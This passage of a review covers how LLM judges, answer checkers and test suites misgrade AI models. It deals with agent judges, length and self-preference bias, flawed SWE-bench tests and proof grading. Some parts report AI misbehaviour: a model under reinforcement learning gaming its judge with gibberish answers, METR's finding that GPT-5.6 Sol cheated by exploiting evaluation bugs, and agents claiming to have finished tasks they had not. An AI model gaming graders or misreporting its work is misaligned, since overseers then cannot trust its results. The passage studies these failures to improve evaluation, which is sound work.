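Li also predicted that judges would accept more failures if they could read the agent's closing message, which typically says what the agent has done. The test of this prediction, unlike the comparisons between agents, was a randomized experiment. For 21 agents and 100 issues, each judge graded the patch alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different issue.

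The agent's own message changed the false acceptance rate by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and the 95% intervals rule out average increases of more than about 3.5 points. The unrelated message made no difference either. Persuasive closing messages therefore cannot explain why the judges accept more of strong agents' failures, and the main experiment did not include them.

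Customer-service agents may be different. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied cases where an agent claims to have finished a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. In conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, judges relied on confident closing language instead of checking what had changed. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges in Li's experiment could examine the patch itself, so the agent's message may have influenced them less. Advani's score pools many agents, so it doesn't show whether judges get worse as agents improve.

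### A judge with a stricter definition of success

The clearest wrong decision in Li's study came from τ-bench's retail tasks, where one judge's scores would have led a company to choose the worse agent. The database check put GPT-4o 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three judges also scored GPT-4o lower but overstated the gap. Another judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude, with a 95% interval of 11.8 to 24.1.

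Li traced this to Claude's habit of sending the customer a message and using a tool in the same turn, which the τ-bench policy tells agents not to do. Claude did this in every conversation, on average 7.4 times in each successful retail one, while GPT-4o did it in fewer than half of its successful retail conversations. The habit did not affect the customer's order, and the database check does not test for it, but the prompt instructed judges to check that the agent had followed the policy.

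GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited this rule in 31.7% of those rejections. It never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successes. Li's figures imply that GPT-6 Sol rejected about 90% of Claude's successes and 68% of GPT-4o's. If it had accepted every conversation where it cited the rule, the figure for Claude would have been about 61%. The rule could therefore account for the whole gap, although GPT-6 Sol might have rejected some of those conversations for other reasons too.

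This error arose because GPT-6 Sol applied the policy it had been given, while the reference label measured something else. The error had nothing to do with subtle mistakes or the agent's strength. A new version of an agent could acquire or lose such a habit, which would change the judge's error rate.

The other three judges erred in the opposite direction, accepting Claude's failures 17 to 23 points more often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks. Claude was the stronger agent, so this fits the trend on SWE-bench, but with only two agents, the gap could equally come from a difference in style.

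A judge that has passed a check against human ratings can also define success differently from the developer. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated how satisfying 150 customer-service conversations were, without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfying, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. LLM judges reproduced these ratings well, so they would have passed a validation against people even though their ratings carried almost no information about whether the agent had succeeded.

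### Other studies of agents

Few other studies provide evidence about a trend with agent strength, and AgentRewardBench comes closest. In Li's reanalysis, all 15 automated graders accepted failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5.0 points on average. All 15 accepted failures by Llama 3.3, the weakest agent, less often, by 6.7 points. But the 15 results are not independent because the graders judged the same four agents, and four agents are too few for the trend to be statistically significant. Only five of the 14 LLM judges showed clear task-conditioned error after Li corrected for the number of tests.

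The consequences there were also milder. The errors widened the gap between Llama 3.3 and the better agents, which offset some of the attenuation. When judges and experts led to different decisions, the judge had usually missed a real difference.

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) used a larger part of the same dataset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under expert labels, but GPT-4o ranked first under labels from GPT-4o mini. The experts' labels put the two agents' success rates about one point apart (33.9% and 32.8%), so a small bias was enough to swap them. This is a difference between agents, not evidence of a trend across versions. The same applies to Li's report that judges on Online-Mind2Web, another benchmark of web agents, inflated some agents' success more than others'.

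Bodhwani and colleagues tested a much wider range of agents on τ²-bench. They used 14 models from six companies, most of them at two settings, which gave 25 agents. They compared LLM judges' rankings of these agents with rankings from the benchmark's own check of whether the task was done. Across all the agents, the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark. It ranked the worse of two agents higher less than 1% of the time when their success rates were at least 10 points apart, but 31% of the time when they were closer.

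Among the 11 best agents, none of the four judges had a correlation above 0.51. The judges may be less accurate on strong agents, but range restriction would also produce low correlations, as it did for translation metrics. Bodhwani and colleagues likewise attribute the result to the agents being nearly equal. The benchmark's own success rates have a standard error of about 3 points for most of these agents, so some agents with lower success rates may have been better than those ranked above them.

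They also argue that weak judges are not the cause, because the strongest judges did no better among the top 11. That argument is less convincing, since the judges could share a bias. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both gave the top three places to OpenAI's agents, two of which ranked only seventh and ninth on the benchmark. Judges therefore seem to have overrated particular agents, but the study did not compare false acceptance between strong and weak agents on the same tasks, which a test of Li's trend would need.

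In *GAUGE*, a judge that rated only how satisfying the conversation felt overstated the success of most Mistral and Qwen agents by 20 to 40 points, but was close to correct for the strongest agents. This appears to contradict the trend, but the judge's ratings of individual conversations were no better than guessing at whether the task had succeeded. The overstatement in a score like that shrinks as agents succeed more often, without the judge getting any better at recognizing failures.

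A deployed grader can also miss so many defects that its accuracy has little room to fall. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an agent that their company built to take food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in 100 conversations that the automated check had passed. After the developers made fixes, reviewers found that some of the old defects had returned, and the check missed those too. The LLM judge had often described the defects in its notes, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed never used those notes.

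## Do length and self-preference biases make grader error depend on the model?

LLM judges can favour a response for reasons other than its quality. Two of the best-known biases are preferences for longer responses and for the judge's own writing. Either could cause the kind of differential error that Li measured, but only if it helps one model more than another.

### When a bias cancels

Suppose a judge scores responses out of 100 and adds one undeserved point for every 100 words. An old model's responses deserve 70 and a new model's deserve 72.

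| | Old model | New model, same length | New model, longer | New model, shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deserved score | 70 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Average words | 300 | 300 | 700 | 100 |
| Reported score | 73 | 75 | 79 | 73 |
| New model's measured lead | | 2 | 6 | 0 |

If both models write 300 words, each gains three points and the measured lead is correct. If the new model writes 700 words, its lead triples, and if it writes 100, its lead disappears. In general,

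measured difference = true difference + β × (t_new − t_old)

where *t* is the average amount of some trait in a model's responses and β is the number of undeserved points the judge gives per unit of that trait. The bias cancels if both models have the same amount of the trait, however large β is. It still makes both scores too high, which matters if there is a fixed pass mark.

Developers can estimate β by checking the judge on old outputs, but only if those outputs vary in the trait. If every response they check is about 300 words long, they learn almost nothing about how the judge would treat a 700-word response.

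Position bias, a preference for whichever response comes first, is easier to deal with. If each model comes first equally often, neither gains an advantage. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had open models from four families judge pairs of responses in both orders. The judges chose the first response 77.8% of the time, and in 55.4% of pairs the verdict reversed when the order changed. Random indecision can't explain so many reversals, because if a judge chose a given response with probability p in either order, two independent verdicts would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The researchers counted reversed pairs as ties, which cancels the position bias but also discards any real preference the judge had.

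Newer judges vary widely in position bias. Among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of verdicts for the first response differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points, while Qwen 3 8B's differed by 19.2 points.

### Length

Zheng and colleagues (2023), who introduced MT-Bench, were among the first to report that LLM judges favour longer responses. In one test, they padded responses with a reworded copy of their own list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model usually preferred the padded version, while GPT-4 seldom did. This preference was an error because the padding added no information.

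The bias was a practical problem for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares each model's responses with those of a baseline model. A developer could raise a model's win rate just by making it write more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues tried to remove this advantage with a logistic regression. In simplified form, it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = q + β tanh(d) + h

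Here *p* is the probability that the judge prefers the model's response to the baseline's, and *q* is the model's general advantage. The length difference, *d*, is measured in standard deviations, and tanh keeps its effect between −β and β, so a few very long responses can't dominate. The last term, *h*, allows for some prompts suiting one model better than the other. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero, recalculate *p* for every prompt and average the results to get the length-controlled win rate. For example, if *q* is 0.2, *h* is 0 and the length term is 0.3 on every prompt, the raw win rate is 62% and the length-controlled one is 55%.

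The regression uses the judge's verdicts rather than human labels, so it can't show whether the judge was right to prefer a longer response. If a model writes more because it covers more of the question, the correction may remove credit the model deserves. The regression also depends on the length difference varying from prompt to prompt. If a new model's responses are all longer than the baseline's by a similar amount, the regression can't separate β from q.

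Norman and colleagues suggest that length bias has since become a minor problem. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict, and it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But there are several reasons not to conclude that current judges ignore length:

- Although the whole study contains about 541,000 judgments, the length result comes only from MT-Bench, which has 2,391 pairs of responses. These date from 2023, so none came from a current reasoning model.
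- The correlation takes no account of quality. If longer responses are usually better, an impartial judge would show a positive correlation, and a correlation of zero could mean that the judge penalizes length.
- With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction. It is surprising that all 21 were closer to zero than that, although the judges graded the same pairs and so might have shared the same luck.

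Norman and colleagues warn that the result covers one prompt and one way of measuring length bias. They also turned off or limited most judges' built-in reasoning, which could affect how the judges respond to length.

Reasoning models often produce a lot of text before they answer, but a judge is usually given only the final response, so length bias will affect a comparison only if the new model's final responses differ in length from the old one's. A difference of 2,000 words may change a judge's scores even if a difference of 100 doesn't, and we can't tell from the MT-Bench result whether it would. Repeating Zheng and colleagues' padding experiment with current judges and much longer responses would test this more directly.

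### Self-preference and familiar text

A judge's preference for its own writing is harder to measure, because the judge may really have written the better response. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied this with news summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. They had no human ratings of the summaries, so they compared two judges' preferences on the same pairs. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agree about quality, and GPT-4 prefers its own summaries with an average probability of 0.7, then GPT-3.5 should prefer its own with a probability of 0.3. For every pair of models, the two probabilities added up to more than 1.

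They then asked whether judges favour their own summaries because they recognize them. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries. When the researchers labelled each summary with the wrong author, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own on one dataset but not clearly on the other.

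Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that self-recognition causes self-preference. They also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels in two summaries, and these models showed the same relationship between the two. That makes a side effect specific to self-recognition training less likely, but it is also consistent with something else causing both.

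*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposes a simpler cause, that judges prefer text that is more predictable to them. The paper first measures self-preference against human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested.

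Random mistakes in people's votes could produce much of this gap. Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 90 of 100 pairs and people choose the wrong one 10% of the time. They vote for the other response 18 times, and nine of those votes are mistakes. A perfect judge would then agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes against it, a gap of 0.49 without any self-preference. These percentages are invented, but people in the study preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of the pairs, so even a low rate of mistakes would noticeably widen the gap.

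The researchers looked at *perplexity*, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Four of the six open judges favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, as did several Llama models in a follow-up. The pattern was similar whether or not the four judges had written one of the responses. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a preference for low-perplexity text would look like self-preference. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the four judges slightly underrated its own responses. The researchers also couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias.

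### Deserved and undeserved preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers instead of relying on human votes. Eleven open models compared their own responses with those of seven other models. Stronger models preferred their own responses more often, but mostly because those responses were correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own response on mathematics questions where exactly one response was right, that choice was correct 97% of the time.

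However, when a strong model's own answer was wrong, it usually still preferred that answer to a correct one. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of such cases in mathematics and 73% on the factual questions. Weaker models did so less often, although they gave more wrong answers. Reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem.

This still doesn't prove that the judge favours its own answers, because a judge that got a question wrong may accept the same mistake from any model, as happens with the shared errors that inflate some models' scores. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how much more often the judge preferred its own wrong answer than the substitute. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained.

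The table shows some of their results on MMLU. The percentages are average probabilities, so they differ slightly from Chen and colleagues' figures, which are based on counts of verdicts.

| Judge | Questions the judge got wrong | Preference for own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 145 | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 123 | 43.2% | 0.9 points |
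| Qwen2.5-7B | 111 | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

Some self-preference remained, and it was largest for some of the strongest judges. But on the mathematics questions, seven of the 11 judges showed no excess self-preference. When the researchers repeated the experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to prefer an inferior summary of its own than an inferior summary by another model. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so that result depends on another LLM judge.

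Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made judges defend their own wrong answers less, but the benefit was inconsistent once Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the control. Reasoning may mostly help judges catch mistakes in any answer, including their own.

Another model's wrong answer may be more obviously wrong, which weakens the control. Limiting the control to answers with the same mistake gave similar but noisier results. If some control answers came from the judge's own family, the subtraction would also remove part of any preference for that family.

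Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, proposes "gold judgments" as a stand-in for true quality. When Roytburg and colleagues reused that study's data, the gold judgments were majority votes of three other LLM judges, which may have biases of their own.

### Preference for a model family

Developers can avoid using a model to judge itself, but they often use a judge from the same company or model family. Awuni and colleagues tested whether this affects the judgments, using a larger and a smaller model from each of four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No model judged its own responses. Each family's judge compared responses from every pair of families on 194 prompts.

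An obvious test is whether the Qwen judge prefers Qwen's responses to everyone else's. It did, by 16 points, but Qwen's responses were also the best. Awuni and colleagues separate the two effects by writing the share of comparisons that family *c* wins with judge *j* as

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

where μ is the overall average, a_j is the judge's general leniency, b_c is the family's strength, and γ_jc is any extra support this judge gives this family. A judge's leniency cancels when it compares two models, whereas γ does not. The b terms add up to zero across the four families, and so do the γ terms for any one judge or any one family. Comparing a judge's support for its own family, f, with its average support for the other three therefore gives

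b_f − (−b_f / 3) + γ_ff − (−γ_ff / 3) = (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff)

which mixes strength with favouritism. Instead, the researchers kept the responses fixed and changed the judge. The b terms are then identical and drop out, leaving (4/3)γ_ff.

| Family | Wins with its own family's judge | Wins with the other three judges | Difference (from unrounded figures) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
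| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

All four families did better with their own judge, by 6.7 points on average. The obvious test would have missed this favouritism for Yi because its responses were weak. An advantage of 6.7 points is large for a leaderboard. In the version of AlpacaEval that the researchers examined, the median gap between adjacent models in the top ten was 1.1 points.

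The preference hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for response length, general similarity in style or human verdicts on a subset of the pairs. Judges assigned word fragments in their own family's responses about twice the probability they assigned those in other families' responses. Adjusting for this familiarity in the regression reduced the family effect by 61%. This fits Wataoka and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

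These were fairly weak judges from 2024. When two human raters agreed on a verdict, the judges matched it only 57% of the time. The method also measures each judge against the other three, so it can't detect a bias that all four share. If every judge overrated long responses, the extra wins would count towards b_c as if they reflected real strength.

Evidence from newer judges is limited. The small judges that graded business questions and the judges in *GAUGE* showed no clear tendency to favour models from their own companies. However, neither study measured the size of any such preference, so a modest one could still exist.

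### When a new model arrives

If a developer replaces one model with another from the same family, family preference may largely cancel, because the judge favours both. The preference matters more when the new model comes from a different family. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, model families won an average of 55.1% of comparisons when the judge came from their own family and 48.3% when it did not. If the same preference applied elsewhere, switching from an unrelated model to an equally good one from the judge's family would appear to raise the win rate by about 7 percentage points. Checking the judge on the old model's outputs would not reveal this bias.

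A judge's preference for models from its own family could also fade with newer generations, because changes in the company's training data and methods may make those models write less like the judge. This is only an inference from the familiarity results, since none of these experiments followed one judge across several generations of a family.

A new model can also resemble the judge without belonging to its family. Developers often train models on text from a stronger model, and if that model is also the judge, the new model's writing may be similar to the judge's own. Dawei Li and colleagues (2025) called this *preference leakage* and reported that judges favoured models trained on the judges' outputs.

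*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference bias in a small test. The researchers fine-tuned two models on up to 3,800 examples of coaching conversations for dental hygiene students, written by Claude Sonnet 5. Five judges then scored the models' responses to 200 new scenarios. None met the researchers' criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. But the test could easily have missed a small bias, because the criterion required the training-data effect to appear in every model and no dental expert had graded the responses.

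Conversely, a judge may penalize a model whose style is unfamiliar to it. In a pairwise comparison, an undeserved preference for the more familiar response penalizes the other. Wataoka and colleagues' results support this for differences in perplexity, but they don't show that newer models' responses are generally less familiar to older judges. If many developers train on similar data, a new model's writing may be quite predictable. A judge can also penalize a specific habit, as GPT-6 Sol did with Claude's on τ-bench, and that doesn't require the text to be unfamiliar.

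A panel of judges from different families should reduce family preference, although a new model whose family has no judge on the panel could be at a disadvantage. Awuni and colleagues found that unbalanced panels gave a different result from a balanced one in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons.

Developers can check whether a judge favours models from its own family without collecting human labels, by having several judges grade both the old and the new model. Suppose the new model scores nine points higher than the old one with a judge from the new model's family, but an average of three points higher with three unrelated judges. The six extra points suggest favouritism, because a real improvement should appear in all four judges' scores, and each judge's general leniency raises both models' scores and so cancels out. They don't prove it, because the related judge could also be better at recognizing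 the improvement. This comparison also wouldn't reveal a preference for length that all four judges shared, so people would still need to grade some of the new model's longer responses.

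## Do answer checkers and test suites misgrade unfamiliar solutions?

An answer checker or test suite grades only the final answer or what the code does, so it can't favour a model's writing style. But people write the rules and tests in advance with certain solutions in mind, so a correct solution of another kind may fail, and a wrong one may pass.

### Correct answers in an unexpected form

Rule-based mathematics checkers usually err by rejecting correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 of a small model's answers to 500 problems and wrongly accepted none. One rejected answer was a decimal where the answer key had a fraction. *TinyV* (2025) identifies natural language, in either the response or the key, as the main cause of false rejections.

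*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one study, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. Two configurations of the same software disagreed on about half of the rewritten answers, so users can't infer a checker's sensitivity from its name alone.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested whether false rejections become more common as the graded model gets stronger. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected answers from two weaker models that reason briefly and two stronger ones that reason at length. GPT-4o provided the reference labels by comparing each answer with the key, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 (a kappa of 0.93).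 A popular checker from the company Hugging Face accepted an average of 92% of the stronger models' correct answers, a much lower share than for the weaker models.

Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to the complicated problems that strong models solve and weak models fail. Checkers often reject correct answers to these problems. The table shows three checkers' sensitivity on answers by one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last column covers subjects such as physics and finance.

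| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Sensitivity is lower on Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset, even though the graded model is the same. This supports Huang and colleagues' explanation, because a checker's marginal error rates can differ between models that solve different mixes of problems, even without the task-conditioned error that Li tested for. But Huang and colleagues did not compare the models on problems that all of them solved, so the strong models may also have written their answers in less common forms.

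One remedy is to have an LLM judge recheck the answers that the rules reject. With a judge trained for this task, the share of correct answers accepted on Skywork-OR1 rose from 88% to 98%, and 98% of all accepted answers were still correct. An LLM alone can be much less accurate than the rules. On the 500 problems where the rule-based checker made 52 errors, an LLM wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168.

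A judge that does well on ordinary answers can also fail on strange ones. Huang and colleagues trained a judge that outperformed its base model in ordinary tests, then used it to reward a model during reinforcement learning. After about 450 steps, the judge's rewards rose well above what GPT-4o would have given. The model being trained had started to answer with a single bracket or long stretches of gibberish, and the judge accepted these answers. A judge that gave its verdict without writing out reasoning did not have this problem.

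### Tests that reject working code

Li's reference labels came from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Programmers wrote each of its test sets to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject another fix that works equally well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each audited task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138.

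In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details missing from the task description. For example, one suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, so it rejects any solution that uses a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features outside the described task. One description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a fix for three. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

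These percentages cover only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were those its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. The true share could be higher because the other 362 tasks were not audited, although o3's consistent success on them shows that they can be solved. Epoch AI, a research organization, had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark was flawed.

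OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, with five engineers on each task, found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

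Models can pass some of the broken tasks. The best pass rate OpenAI reports is 80.3%, but only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, even by the lower count of broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. These made up 4.1% of the benchmark in the agents' review and 9.4% in the engineers'. By either count, they are too few to explain the 80.3% pass rate, so models must also have passed some tasks with other flaws.

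Memorization may be part of the explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about this parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for some tasks.

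This is differential error, but it favours newer models. A narrow test rejects working code from a model that was not trained on the original fix and accepts code from a model that has memorised the expected names. If newer models were trained on more of the fixes, tests will wrongly reject less of their code, and their scores will rise even if they are no better at programming.

### The ceiling effect

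As the possible faults in Li's reference labels illustrated, a fixed false rejection rate accounts for more of a stronger model's recorded failures. This ceiling effect grows quickly as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose a grader rejects 3% of correct solutions and never accepts a wrong one. If a share *x* of a model's solutions is correct, the share of its recorded failures that are really grader errors is

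0.03x / (1 − x + 0.03x)

| True accuracy | Reported accuracy | Grader errors, as a share of recorded failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 48.5% | 3% |
| 80% | 77.6% | 11% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 21% |
| 95% | 92.2% | 36% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 75% |

J is 0.97 in every row, so the grader has not become less accurate. It still compares models well, since a true difference of 5 points appears as 4.85. But someone who reads a strong model's recorded failures to find its weaknesses will often be looking at correct solutions. Once true accuracy passes about 97%, most recorded failures are correct solutions that the grader rejected.

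The ceiling effect also helps explain the high figure in OpenAI's first audit. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified after progress had slowed (the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months), and it chose tasks that a strong model often failed. This sample will contain many flawed tasks even if the tests are as good as they were when the benchmark came out in 2024.

The table assumes that every correct solution has the same chance of rejection. If the flaws are instead concentrated in particular tasks, they cap the score. For example, if all 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. Two models near that cap could then look equally good even if one were much better.

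### Tests that accept bad code

Test suites also pass incorrect solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval, an older coding benchmark, 80 times as many tests, which lowered pass rates by as much as 28.9%. But adding tests can create new errors. In another study, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

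*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the SWE-bench Verified tests with a stricter standard, approval by project maintainers. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects whether they would accept patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the original human patches they saw, so METR adjusted the models' results to account for this. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

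The gap between the tests' scores and the maintainers' scores seemed to widen by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the estimate fell to 4.1 (standard error 12.1). METR therefore calls this weak evidence that the maintainers' scores are improving more slowly than the tests' scores.

However, the tests' specificity (the share of bad patches they reject) could fall sharply even if the share of passing patches that are bad stayed the same. The oldest model passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues and the newest on 63. Suppose maintainers would reject half of each model's passing patches and all of its failing ones. The tests would then reject 65 of the old model's 80 bad patches (81%), but only 32 of the new model's roughly 64 (50%).

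METR's breakdown of the failures suggests how this could happen. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches hardly rose, but fewer patches failed the tests and more had poor code quality as their only fault. This resembles the shift from blatant to subtle errors that causes spectrum bias. But the tests were not meant to measure code quality, so some of the difference between test results and maintainers' judgments arises because the maintainers define success more strictly.

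The maintainers also reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which concentrated on tasks that a strong model often failed. The maintainers' sample is also small, so the true share of issues with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as 19%.

A model can also pass by cheating. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it measured the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

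- Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software, so a grader that accepted cheating would have favoured it over earlier models. Counting cheating as failure corrects this only for the cheating METR detects. Cheating also depends on more than a model's strength. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects it, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 13 leading models in which the rate ranged from 0% to 22.3%.

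### Long reasoning and written proofs

An answer checker accepts a correct final answer even when the reasoning behind it is faulty. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 experts graded 5,062 proofs by six models. On problems with a final answer, also requiring a correct proof lowered o3's accuracy by almost 30% but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 8%. The two models belong to the same generation, so a checker can overrate one model far more than another even when neither is much newer.

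*Process reward models* are language models trained to grade each step of the reasoning, which should help catch such faults. But they can reward the wording instead of the logic. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, rephrasing the responses of a model trained against a process reward model removed 43% of the gain in reward. In another, a process reward model that received no further training became less accurate as the graded model's training continued. Similarly, judges trained on older answers miss some of what they could learn from newer ones.

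LLM judges can also grade a whole proof at once. GPT-5 judged proofs in the Open Proof Corpus correctly 90.8% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other (90.4%). This average doesn't show whether GPT-5 was less accurate on the stronger models' proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a proof grader that gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and marking guidelines. The researchers consider it a reasonable proxy for experts but relied on human grading for their main results.

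*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* found that the best judge changed between samples and benchmarks. Requiring several judges to all approve a proof led to fewer false acceptances than a majority vote, but rejected more correct proofs.

In one comparison, an LLM judge seems to have graded a stronger model more accurately than weaker ones. *GTBench* (2026) had the judge and human experts grade proofs in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. The judge marked 82% of GPT-5's proofs correct and the experts marked 81% correct, a closer agreement than for any other model. All the other models produced correct proofs less than a third of the time.

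But a judge with fixed error rates can give the right overall score when the graded model has one particular accuracy (75% in Lee and colleagues' example) and the wrong score at other accuracies. For this judge, that accuracy may be near 81%, so the close match for GPT-5 doesn't show that the judge graded its individual proofs more accurately. The judge and the experts also disagreed about what was wrong with some proofs, and the researchers suspect that the judge struggles to detect subtle errors in definitions when a proof is long.

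A judge may also penalize a valid proof because it uses an unfamiliar approach. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared an LLM's grading of students' work with that of teaching assistants. The LLM sometimes compared a student's proof directly with the instructor's solution and lowered the grade if the approaches were very different. It also often required more explicit reasoning than the assistants did. On one part of a problem, which built on earlier parts, two groups of assistants agreed with each other 93.3% of the time, but the LLM agreed with each group only 33.3% of the time.

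These were students' proofs, so the study doesn't show how often AI models' proofs are misgraded in the same way. The problem may matter more for a strong model that finds proofs nobody expected. A validation can reveal it only if the reference labels give credit for unusual but valid proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), the 48 expert graders were told to give full marks to any logically complete proof, even if it differed from the reference solution.

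A judge that disagrees with one expert is not always wrong. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts gave exactly the same grade to only 32.3% of 65 answers.

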